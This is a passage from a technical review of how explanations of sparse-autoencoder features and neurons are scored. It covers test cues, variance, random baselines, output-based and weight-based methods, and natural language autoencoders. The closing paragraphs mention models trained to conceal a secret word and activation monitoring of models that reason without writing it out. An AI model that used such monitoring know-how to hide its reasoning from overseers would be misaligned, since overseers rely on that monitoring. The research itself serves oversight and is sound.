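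Suppose the "stop" component is also weakly active on the negation, so that its activations in "Please don't stop now" are 1 on "don", 2 on "'t" and 8 on "stop". Only "stop" reaches the cutoff of 2.4 and gets a mark, but all three tokens count towards n. If the other activating contexts are similar, the test looks like this:

```
Please don't <<stop>> now
They <<walked>> to <<the>> <<river>>
```

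One mark means yes and three marks mean no, whatever the explanation says.

On the stored runs, a rule that answers "no" whenever a context has exactly n marks had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that had read the explanations averaged 0.838.

This rule has an advantage, because it uses n, which the test's code computes from the true activations and doesn't give to the scorer. But a scorer can usually work out n from the marks alone. A second rule, which answers "no" to the contexts with the most marks in the run, reached 0.905. Chen found this rule after looking at the data, so it might have fitted those features by luck. Chen then tried it unchanged on 500 new features, where it reached 0.902 against the scorers' 0.844. For Gemma 2 2B, the rule that uses n again did much better than the scorers, at 0.981 against 0.794, but there were only 27 stored runs, too few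 to show whether the second rule does too.

The position of the activation is another cue. Neuronpedia's contexts for this SAE are 17 tokens long and centred on the peak, so 91.3% of the activating ones have their highest activation on the ninth token. In a simulation test, a rule that predicts 1 for the ninth token and 0 for all others gets an average correlation of 0.732. Chen also ran two real scorers on 49 of the features, and both did much worse than the rule even with the correct explanations. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.39, and Jev, a commercial model that chooses among listed answers instead of writing text, scored 0.48.

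The answers in fuzzing can also be guessed from the centre of the context. The marks in activating contexts nearly always include the ninth token, but the marks in non-activating contexts nearly always miss it, because the code restarts its random number generator each time and so picks the same positions. Saying "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked scored 0.979. If the positions were truly random, it would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the scorers.

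The current version of EleutherAI's software has its own cue. It uses 32-token contexts and always marks the same position, near the end, in non-activating ones. Only 4.3% of the activating contexts have a mark there, and a rule based on that position reached 0.978. SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for comparing SAEs, uses detection instead of fuzzing. Its contexts have no marks, so a rule based on marks can't be applied.

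### How much a cue can be worth

A short calculation gives the highest score that any rule could get from the marks. Let q₊ be the share of activating contexts to which a rule says "yes", and q₋ the share of non-activating ones. Then

BA = ½ (q₊ + 1 − q₋) = ½ (1 + q₊ − q₋)

A rule that depends only on the number of marks must treat all contexts with the same number alike. The difference q₊ − q₋ is then largest if the rule says "yes" to exactly those numbers that are more common in activating contexts. The result is the total variation distance (TV), which measures how far apart two distributions are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap:

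TV = ½ Σ |P₊(s) − P₋(s)|

BA ≤ ½ (1 + TV)

Here P₊(s) and P₋(s) are the shares of activating and non-activating contexts that have s marks. Take these invented shares:

| Number of marks | Activating contexts | Non-activating contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 10% | 100% |

The differences are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.9, so TV is 0.9 and no rule that only counts marks can score above 0.95. A rule that answers "no" when there are three marks and "yes" otherwise scores exactly 0.95, because it correctly classifies 90% of the activating contexts and all of the others. The same formula gives the bound for rules that use any other property of the marks, such as their positions. Giving both kinds of context the same distribution of marks removes the cue, because TV is then 0 and every rule that uses only the marks scores 0.5.

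A similar formula covers the centre rule in simulation. If only centre tokens are ever active, its correlation is

r = √[(1 − π) / (1 − π + κ²)]

where π is the share of tokens at the centre and κ is the standard deviation of the centre activations divided by their average. With 17-token contexts, π is 1/17. Suppose 20 of 25 contexts have the same activation at the centre and the other five have none. Then κ is 0.5 and the rule scores 0.89. For real features the score is lower, because other tokens are active too and some peaks are off-centre. The explanation does not appear anywhere in the formula.

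In OpenAI's simulation tests, the cue is the contrast between strongly activating and random texts. Splitting the correlation into a within-text and a between-text term shows how much of a score comes from this contrast. The split is exact because the deviations from a text's average add up to zero, which makes them uncorrelated with the averages. Chen used this split to compare Jev with GPT-4's published predictions for 400 of OpenAI's neurons, based on the same explanations. Jev scored 0.197 and GPT-4 scored 0.160. The between-text term contributed 0.027 of Jev's 0.037 lead, and the within-text term contributed 0.010. Jev had no detectable lead when measured by rank correlation. Predicting 1 for every token in the five strongest texts and 0 for the rest, which doesn't distinguish between tokens in the same text, would have scored 0.227, more than either model.

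### Whether scorers use the cues

To test whether the cue affected the scorer, Chen gave each non-activating context the pattern of marks from an activating context of the same length. The two rules fell to chance, at 0.499 for counting marks and 0.494 for the centre. Llama 3.1 70B, which had produced half of the stored runs, scored 0.861 with the original marks and 0.001 lower with the new ones. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.028 higher with the new marks, so the original marks may have made the test slightly harder for it.

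Google had retired Gemini 2.0 Flash, the scorer for most of the other runs, so Chen could only examine its stored answers. Gemini accepted activating contexts 24 percentage points less often when the centre token had no mark. For Llama the difference was only 4 points, which could be due to chance. This suggests that Gemini's lower acceptance rate is probably not just because contexts with an off-centre peak are harder to judge, since that should have affected Llama too.

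There is also direct evidence that some scorers use the explanation. Chen built new simulation tests from 64-token windows, with the peak at a random position. The centre rule scored 0.003 on these tests. Jev scored 0.331 with the correct explanations and 0.013 with explanations of other features. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with the correct explanations and 0.019 with the others. The within-text term contributed 0.285 of Jev's 0.331.

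Trained scorers are attractive because they take little compute, but when the training data contains cues, much of what they learn can be those cues rather than how to use the explanations. Chen trained a small model on the 17-token contexts to predict which tokens are active, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same model trained without any explanations scored 0.438. On the 64-token windows, the version trained with explanations fell to 0.193.

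These results make absolute scores hard to interpret. Jev's average fell from 0.478 on the 17-token contexts to 0.331 on the new windows for the same explanations. In a further experiment, using 17 tokens instead of 64 raised the score by 0.084, while centring the peak changed it by only −0.006, so the gap came from length rather than position. Two studies that use different window lengths can therefore report different scores for equally good explanations.

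Published rankings may still be right, and Chen did not find that the cues had distorted them. Jev ranked 49 features similarly on the old contexts and the new windows, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Its ranking on the old contexts correlated less strongly (0.51) with the ranking by the centre rule. If the cue had largely determined the order, the second correlation should have been higher. But when Chen added a centre cue to real data, it raised the scores without changing the order much, so nobody knows whether this test would detect a real distortion.

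Chen also rescored two SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. Paulo and colleagues had reported median fuzzing scores of 0.76 for the larger SAE and 0.73 for the smaller one. Matching the marks changed the gap by only 0.004. However, Llama had not reproduced the published gap. It gave the smaller SAE a slightly higher score, and the margin of error on the difference included zero. The cues therefore don't seem to explain the published difference, but that difference may not be robust.

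### Scoring the same features again

A test without any cues could still give a different result each time. Van der Ben and colleagues repeated four tests on features of two subject models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They used four corpora, five random draws of activating examples, two explainers and three rewordings of each explanation. For comparison, they also scored three SAE architectures. The table gives their estimate of the percentage of variation in scores that comes from each choice.

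| Subject model and test | Corpus | Random draw | Explainer | Wording | SAE architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Pythia, detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Pythia, fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Pythia, purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Apertus, simulation | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Apertus, detection | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Apertus, fuzzing | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
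| Apertus, purity | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

The main text of the study gives somewhat different percentages, such as 59 instead of 50 for the random draw in the first row, but architecture contributes little in both versions. The corpus figures need some caution because the four corpora include Wikipedia and computer code, and a feature that responds to code should score differently on them. Such differences can't explain the effect of the random draw, since all the draws come from the same corpus.

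A simulation score can depend heavily on which sample is drawn. For one Pythia feature, five explanations with nearly the same meaning had scores ranging from −0.18 to 0.73. Checking that an explainer gives consistent answers therefore doesn't replace repeating the test.

The lists of highest-scoring features were also unstable. For simulation, detection and purity, the top tens from two different draws shared about as few features as two random sets of ten out of 250 would, which is 0.4 on average. A researcher who picks the "most interpretable" features from a single draw may therefore be picking them nearly at random. Rewording the explanations had less effect in Apertus, where about nine of the top ten features stayed on the list for simulation and detection.

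Part of this instability probably comes from the size of the tests. Each detection score rests on ten activating and ten random texts. Suppose a scorer rejects all the random texts and accepts 22% of the activating ones. Its expected score is 0.61, close to the averages for Pythia, and the standard deviation from chance alone is

½ × √(0.22 × 0.78 / 10) ≈ 0.065

The features' scores within one draw had a standard deviation of only 0.05 to 0.06. Chance could produce differences of that size even if all the explanations were equally good, so a stable ranking was hardly possible. Larger tests should produce a more stable ranking.

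The average simulation score over about 240 Pythia features ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws. With that many features, chance differences between them would move the average by only about 0.02, so something must have shifted scores across a whole draw together. The study also prompts the model for one number per text instead of one per token, so these results may not apply to simulation as OpenAI defined it.

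Averages over many features can be much steadier than individual scores, because errors that make individual scores useless for ranking features mostly cancel out. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the explanation test from SAEBench on one SAE for Gemma 2 2B with five different random seeds. The average score was 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, so two single runs need to differ by about 0.016 before the difference is reliable.

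Even a steady average may not show which SAE is better. Chanin trained four variants of one architecture, three times each, and compared them with 34 measures. Only seven measures, not including the explanation score, distinguished differences between the variants from random differences between training runs. Chanin could check some of the other measures on artificial data with known features, but not the explanation score, because the data contain no text to explain.

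Chen found no disturbed rankings and van der Ben and colleagues found hardly any stable ones, but these results are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Chen examined whether a fixed flaw in the test favours some features over others. Repeating the test would not expose such a flaw, since it is present in every run and causes no variation between them. Van der Ben and colleagues examined whether the same procedure gives the same ranking with new examples, which even a procedure with no cues at all could fail to do.

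Chen's numbers suggest that rankings can be more stable than those of van der Ben and colleagues, since Jev's two rankings came from different texts. But Chen kept each feature's explanation fixed, while van der Ben and colleagues wrote a new one for every draw. A high rank correlation over all features is also easier to achieve than agreement about the top ten.

### Random networks and random directions

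A high, stable score that depends on the explanation could still be weak evidence of what the subject model has learned. To test this, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared trained Pythia models with versions that had learned nothing because their weights were replaced with random numbers. The models had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained SAEs on the activations of both versions and scored explanations of 100 features from each SAE, mainly by fuzzing.

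In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. The gap was wider in small models, which fits an earlier Anthropic result that such scores clearly separate a trained one-layer model from a random one. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's usual vector in the trained model with random noise, so the same word had a different vector each time. Explanations of the resulting features scored near chance.

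The control also helps rule out the marks as the cause. Heap and colleagues based their fuzzing test on EleutherAI's software, the source of some of the cues Chen found. If their scorer had been answering from the marks, it should have done well on the control too. It didn't, so the explanations for the random networks must have contained real information.

Explanations of a random network can score well because the network still turns the same word into the same vector. An SAE can therefore find a direction that is active only on "stop". "The word stop" is then a correct explanation of that direction, and the high score is justified, but the explanation describes a regularity in the text that the network preserves, not something the network computes.

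Heap and colleagues found a simple measure that does show a difference. For each feature, they calculated how its activation is spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature that is active on a single token has an entropy of 0, and the value rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. In trained models, entropy increased in later layers, as one would expect if later features respond to more abstract patterns. In random networks, it stayed low. High entropy alone proves nothing, since the noise control had the highest values, but entropy and explanation scores together distinguish all three cases.

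In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and made parts of the SAE random instead. An SAE's encoder directions determine when each feature is active, and its decoder directions rebuild the original activations. They used GPT-4o mini to explain 200 features per SAE and tested the explanations on 50 activating and 50 random texts. For one architecture on Gemma 2 2B, features of the normal SAE scored 0.90 on average. Features of an SAE whose decoder had to stay close to its random starting point averaged 0.87 according to the abstract, or 0.88 according to the main text.

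This baseline is less random than it may appear. Each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A direction can satisfy this and still move a long way:

d = 0.8 r + 0.6 u

Here r is the random starting direction, u is any direction perpendicular to it, and d has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with u. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers in each activation vector, and two random directions in that space typically have a similarity of about 1/√2304 ≈ 0.02. A direction that is "near random" can therefore be strongly aligned with a concept the model uses. The encoder, which alone determines which texts activate a feature, was also trained without restriction.

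The stricter baseline gave a much weaker result. Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder at random directions, so training could change what each feature responds to only by adjusting a threshold. About 30% of the features scored above 0.7. Explanation scores therefore detect some of the SAE's learning, but they don't show whether the SAE needed to move its decoder far from a random start. This matters to anyone who treats the decoder's directions as the model's own concepts. All of these interpretability scores come from a single run with random non-activating texts.

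### One explanation for many features

Even a correct explanation may not identify the feature it describes. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* calls this collision, and measures it in the 722 hand-labelled features that include 101 called "plural nouns". Of all the features, 82.1% share their label with at least one other. Choosing one feature out of 722 takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.50 bits of information. If a label a applies to nₐ features, then the label leaves log₂ nₐ bits undetermined, and the average over all N features is

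Σ (nₐ / N) log₂ nₐ

The average for these labels is 2.85 bits, so a reader who knows a feature's label is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2^2.85 ≈ 7 equally likely features.

Detection scores one feature at a time, so it cannot reveal that several features share an explanation. If two features are active on the same texts and have the same explanation, they must get the same score. A shared label becomes a problem when someone claims that a model uses "the plural nouns feature" for some task, because 101 features have that label, across 18 layers and two language models.

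The paper proposes two remedies. The one that needs less computation divides a feature's detection score by the number of features with the same label, so a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would drop to less than 0.01. This seems too crude, because adding a pointless word to a label would make it unique and restore the full score. Exact matching would also miss most duplicates among longer machine-written explanations, which rarely use identical wording even for the same feature.

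The other proposal, discrimination scoring, is more promising. It compares a feature f with a similar feature g, using pairs of texts in which one activates only f and the other only g. The scorer reads the explanation of f and judges how likely each text is to activate f. The score is the share of pairs in which the text that activates f gets the higher rating. The explanation "plural nouns" would score about 0.5 if it described both features equally well. Comparing each feature with eight similar ones, using four pairs for each, would take roughly 32 times as much computation as a single detection score. The paper does not try the method on real features, but tests that take hard negatives from features with similar directions work similarly.

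### Tests with known answers

The most direct way to check a score is to test it on a component whose correct explanation is known. A good measure should give that explanation a higher score than any other, including altered versions of it. The sanity tests in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* apply this idea.

The "stop" component shows why some metrics fail. Suppose a collection of 100,000 tokens contains "stop" 1,000 times, 100 of them after a negation, and half of those negations are "don't". The component has the same activation at all 100 places. A scorer that applies each explanation perfectly to the whole collection gets these results:

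| Explanation | Tokens covered | Balanced accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop after a negation" | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "stop after don't" | 50 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| "the word stop" | 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.31 |

Both measures penalise the explanation that is too narrow. But 900 false alarms barely lower balanced accuracy, because they are less than 1% of the 99,900 tokens where the component is inactive. Testing on more ordinary text would not help. For yes-or-no predictions, balanced accuracy equals the AUC, which is one of the metrics that failed the sanity tests.

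Researchers can use known answers to test the explainer as well as the metric. Chen cites FIND, a 2023 benchmark of functions with known descriptions, as an early example. Khan and colleagues tested their agent in the same way on 84 small transformers. Both tests let researchers compare an explanation with the truth instead of relying on a score. But artificial components may be simpler than real ones, so a method can pass these tests and still have trouble with a large model.

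### How to report a score

Chen and van der Ben and colleagues each end with recommendations for reporting scores. Combined, they give a short procedure:

1. **Remove the cues before scoring.** Cut the contexts so that the peak falls at a random position. For fuzzing, give the non-activating contexts the same patterns of marks as the activating ones. Keep the special token that the subject model expects at the start of a text. When Chen left it out, the recomputed activations had a median correlation of only 0.08 with Neuronpedia's, compared with 0.98 when it was included.
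2. **Score a shuffled explanation.** Run the same test with an explanation that belongs to another feature. What the scorer still achieves comes from the test or the text.
3. **Report the best explanation-free rule.** Choose the rules in advance and run them on the same contexts. By Chen's standard, a score counts as evidence for the explanation only if it is higher than the best rule and the shuffled explanation's score is not. For simulation, also report the within-text part.
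4. **Repeat the test with new random draws.** Van der Ben and colleagues recommend checking what share of the variation comes from stable differences between features. Below 50%, they consider the scores unreliable. The top features should also overlap at least twice as much as chance would predict.
5. **Describe the setup.** State the corpus, the number of examples and how they were chosen, the number of draws, and the exact version of the explainer.

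Most of this takes little compute. The rules don't require a language model, and adding a shuffled explanation only doubles the compute used for scoring. Repeated draws take the most compute because each one requires new explanations and new scores.

Suppose candidate A, "the word stop", scores 0.98 in a detection test with random non-activating contexts, while a shuffled explanation scores 0.51 and the best rule scores 0.50. Five draws all give nearly the same result. The score then clearly measures the explanation, but the explanation is still wrong about "The bus will stop here", so the procedure also needs hard negatives.

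## What activating contexts leave out

Hard negatives, shuffled explanations and repeated draws all test claims about when a component is active. An explanation can pass all of these tests without showing what the component does.

For OpenAI's neuron that is active on full stops, "full stops" could be a perfect explanation whether the neuron helps predict a capital letter or helps count sentences. Setting its activation to zero would tell the two apart, as these invented results show:

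| Measured with the neuron on, then set to zero | If it predicts capitals | If it counts sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the next word has a capital | 0.95, then 0.60 | 0.95, then 0.95 |
| Accuracy when asked how many sentences a text has | 0.90, then 0.90 | 0.90, then 0.50 |

The experiment depends on measuring the right output. Someone who looked only at the next word would conclude that the counting neuron does nothing.

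Explanations often fail to capture a component's effect on the output, as Huang and colleagues found when they copied neurons' activations between runs. In a related result, Paulo and colleagues found that several scores based on activating text correlated negatively with a score based on intervention. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues cite this result in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) and argue that a description should cover both what activates a feature and what it does to the output.

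### Reading the effect from the vocabulary

Each layer of a language model adds to a running vector called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies this vector by a matrix W, the unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. A higher logit makes a token more likely to come next. An SAE feature contributes its own direction v to the activations, so a researcher can put that direction through the same step by itself:

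logits = W · LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies just before W. This method, VocabProj, gives the explainer the 50 tokens with the highest logits and the 50 with the lowest. For the neuron that predicts capitals, the list might begin with "The", "It" and "However".

A related method, TokenChange, measures a feature's effect on the model's output by running the model on 32 random pieces of text, once normally and once with the feature held at a high activation, and listing the tokens whose logits change most on average. Unlike VocabProj, it includes the effects of later layers on the feature's contribution. Neither method has to search a corpus for activating text.

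Gur-Arieh and colleagues give each description two scores:

- **Input score.** A language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones. The description passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the sentences that should activate it.
- **Output score.** The subject model continues openings such as "I think" while the researchers hold the feature at several high activations. They repeat this with two random features. A judge model then picks the set of continuations that fits the description, so chance is one third.

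The input score is easy to satisfy. If the neutral sentences don't activate the feature, an explanation needs only one success out of five to pass. In the running example, "the word stop" would pass if just one sentence happened to include "don't stop".

The researchers tested SAE features from three models and neurons from a fourth. Descriptions based on contexts usually had higher input scores, while those based on effects usually had higher output scores. The gaps reached 15% to 30%. Giving the explainer both kinds of evidence, or joining the separate descriptions, raised both scores for Gemma 2 by 6% to 10% over the best single method. The one exception was the neuron descriptions by Choi and colleagues, which kept the highest input score and had already been selected for their scores on a similar test.

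Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that some of the gain on the input score comes from length, because a longer description gives the sentence writer more chances to include an activating word. But combining the two kinds of evidence can also produce an explanation that neither supports alone. For example, one feature is active on text about competition in business and makes words about war more likely. Together, these two facts suggest that the feature relates to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

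Among 100 features whose descriptions passed both tests, the context-based and vocabulary-based descriptions were similar for 41%. For 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23%, the vocabulary-based description gave a more general version of the same concept. For the remaining 13%, the two descriptions had no clear relation. The comparison left out features with worse descriptions, so these shares may not hold for them.

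The output methods also helped find prompts that activate features that seem never to activate, which make up as much as 29% of the features in some Gemma 2 SAEs. For each of 1,850 such features, the researchers tried 1,600 prompts written from the output descriptions or assembled from the listed tokens. The prompts activated 62% of the features in SAEs trained on the residual stream, but only 9% of those in SAEs trained on feed-forward layers. In 73% of the successes, the prompt was only a start marker and one token. Such a prompt shows that the feature can activate but is weak evidence about what activates it in ordinary text.

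Output-based descriptions don't depend on a corpus and avoid mistaking a cue in the text for the component's purpose, but they have other limitations. VocabProj would probably identify the neuron that predicts capitals, but it might return an arbitrary list for the sentence counter, because later layers use the count and no particular word expresses it. VocabProj also works worse in early layers. TokenChange and the output score both force the feature to a high activation, even where it would normally be inactive, so they show what the feature can do rather than what it usually does. For features in feed-forward layers, output scores reached only about 45% to 50%, not far above chance.

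Newer methods try to account for the layers between a component and the output. The Jacobian lens measures how small changes at an intermediate layer affect what comes later, and averages this effect over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, fits each group separately and largely discards the groups that give poor readings.

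In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons for safety work by combining readings from this lens with activating passages and automatic descriptions. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using them to steer the model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. A combined description can therefore be useful even for a single neuron.

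### Explaining features from the weights

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) interpret features without activating text or an explainer. They work from a feature's encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and its decoder direction, which is what it adds to the activations. They compare the encoder direction with the model's embedding of each token (its vector before the first layer) to list the tokens that should activate the feature. For the decoder direction, they use the same calculation as VocabProj to list the tokens that the feature makes more likely.

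A list counts as meaningful if its top ten tokens are spelled alike, their embeddings point in similar directions, and the feature's effect is concentrated on a few of the top 100 tokens. A typical list that passes includes "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust".

On average across layers, 24.0% of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 25.6% in Gemma 2 9B had output lists that passed. In both models, the share was highest in the first and last layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from almost zero in the first layers to more than 50% in the last. The share of Llama features whose input lists passed was very high at the start and negligible after the first third of the model. Llama's early features therefore seem to recognise tokens, while its late features seem to predict them.

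The figure of about a quarter depends heavily on the cutoffs. Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median of a layer two thirds of the way through the model, so half of that layer's features pass any one test. If the three tests were independent, 12.5% (0.5³) would pass all of them, and if the tests always gave the same result, 50% would. The pattern across layers is better evidence, because it hardly changed when they moved the cutoffs for the output lists between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

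A feature can also fail the tests and still have a clear effect. For example, the neuron that predicts capital letters would promote "The", "It" and "However", which are spelled very differently.

To check the features that passed, Liu and Deng set them to zero in text that strongly activated them. The logit of the feature's top token typically changed by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other features of the same size. A large change is partly to be expected, because the top token is by definition the one the feature's direction favours most. But the experiment shows that later layers don't cancel the effect.

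The weights can also reveal effects that no list of tokens would show. An attention head compares a query from one token with keys from the others, and this comparison determines how much attention each token gets. Liu and Deng calculated how each feature would change the queries and keys in the next layer, and flagged features that strongly influenced some head. Removing a flagged feature changed that head's attention more than removing a comparable feature did, by a median factor of at least 43 for queries and 9 for keys. A sentence counter could work this way, by changing what later tokens attend to. The method would identify it as a feature that directs attention, but would not reveal that it counts sentences.

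This account avoids errors from the corpus, the explainer or the scorer, but it requires someone to choose cutoffs and cannot take context into account. The embedding of "stop" is the same after "don't" as after "will", so the input list for the "stop" component would contain "stop" and its variants, which is candidate A, the explanation that is too broad.

### Training a model to put features into words

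*SAEExplainer* and *SAEVerbalizer*, both from 2026, train a language model to describe a feature from its decoder direction, without any activating text. The prompt is the same for every feature and contains a placeholder. At that position, a program adds the feature's direction v to the model's own activations h:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The factor ‖h‖ scales the direction to the size of the activations around it, and α sets its strength. The model then completes the prompt with an explanation.

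*SAEVerbalizer* uses labels from Neuronpedia as training targets. A judge model first removes labels that are vague or that the activating contexts don't support. The score is the share of new features for which a judge finds that the generated explanation agrees with the Neuronpedia label. These are the results for Gemma 3 27B, in percent, on features with good labels:

| Labels used in training | Random features | Random features, stricter label check | Features that SAE training prioritises, stricter label check |
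|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,500 | 36.4 | 41.3 | 74.0 |
| 12,000 | 48.1 | 49.2 | 80.5 |
| 48,000 | 52.3 | 56.1 | 80.5 |

The untrained model almost never matched the label, but training on 1,500 examples produced most of the improvement. Smaller models did worse, and agreement was lower for features from later layers. With 12,000 labels, agreement on random features fell from 48.1% at layer 16 to 24.5% at layer 53. The trained model also matched 64.4% of the labels for random features from a different SAE for the same layer, without further training.

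The explanations do depend on the direction. With α at a twentieth of its usual value, agreement on random features dropped to 18.9%. When the researchers added together the directions for "river names and descriptions" and "overflowing", the model wrote "river overflow".

Agreement with the reference label is a weak measure of whether an explanation is right, because a model gets credit for copying a mistake in the label and can lose credit for improving on it. For example, Neuronpedia describes one feature as responding to "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model wrote "forever", which is the feature's most active word in every context. Each result comes from a single training run.

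*SAEExplainer* begins with Neuronpedia's labels too, but its preference training then rewards explanations that lead to activating text, whether or not they match a label. The test on new features included the input and output scores of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. The table gives averages over two layers in each of three subject models:

| Source of explanation | Input score (%) | Output score (%) |
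|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 50 | 60 |
| Neuronpedia, default labels | 57 | 59 |
| Neuronpedia, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68 | 62 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-5 | 71 | 63 |
| *SAEExplainer* | 74 | 67 |

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It is normally trained on activations from running text, so the direction of a single feature may be unlike its training inputs.

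*SAEExplainer* has the best averages, though GPT-5 matched or beat it in some layers. Its output score is higher even though the training never rewarded descriptions of a feature's effect. The decoder direction probably supplies information about that effect, since it is what the feature adds to the activations. Yet in Gemma 2 9B, the output score was lowest in the deepest layer tested, at 90% of the model's depth. VocabProj improves towards the end of a model, so its plain list of tokens may be the better guide there.

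Training on activations also made the explanations more distinctive. A test on 2,000 Llama features measured how often features with very different directions get similar explanations. The rate was 3.7% with this training, compared with 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default labels.

Neither method depends on a particular sample of contexts, and both need only one short prompt to explain a new feature. But they learn from labels that other models wrote from activating contexts, so they can inherit the errors in those labels. *SAEExplainer* corrects some of these errors with its activation reward, which penalises broad explanations but not narrow ones.

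The encoder determines when a feature is active, so the decoder direction is also an indirect guide to this. The encoder and decoder directions are closely aligned in the Gemma 2 SAEs that Liu and Deng examined, which may help explain why the approach works there. Where the directions differ, the model has to use the feature's effect to guess when it activates.

### Describing one activation at a time

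A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's whole activation vector at one token. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the subject model together. One copy turns an activation h into a short text, and the other turns the text back into an activation ĥ. The training rewards texts that make ĥ close to h, and the measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

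FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8. This objective doesn't require readable text, but the texts stay readable because both copies first learn from summaries written by Claude, and a penalty keeps the writer close to the style of those summaries.

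An NLA doesn't need activating contexts or a label for each component, and it can pick up information that the model never writes down. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested this on models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. On identical prompts containing none of the secret words, the NLA named a model's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another model's at no more than 2.8%. Since the text was the same, the difference must come from the activations.

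But NLAs also produce false claims about the input. An NLA's explanation for a passage on Korean historical records named a specific source that did not appear in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and that claims recurring at several tokens were more often true.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, and that the text could still be wrong about what the activation does. Anthropic's own results partly support them. Deleting false claims harmed reconstruction less than deleting true ones, but deleting false claims related to the passage harmed it more than deleting unrelated false ones. A false claim can therefore increase the reward somewhat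 if it is about the right topic.

For the neuron that is active on full stops, an NLA would describe everything the model represents at that token, without showing which part comes from the neuron. Running an NLA also takes a lot of compute. The public versions write about 130 tokens for each activation, and in three of the four datasets that Torrielli and colleagues studied, at least 70% of the positions produced nothing relevant to the threat they were looking for. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends reading the descriptions for their themes and confirming findings by other methods.

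Demand for such tools is growing because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it out. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as a reason for Anthropic's interpretability team to put more work into monitoring activations directly. NLAs are still too expensive for much of this work. In May 2026, Anthropic said the cost ruled out explaining every token in a long transcript and monitoring a model at scale during training.
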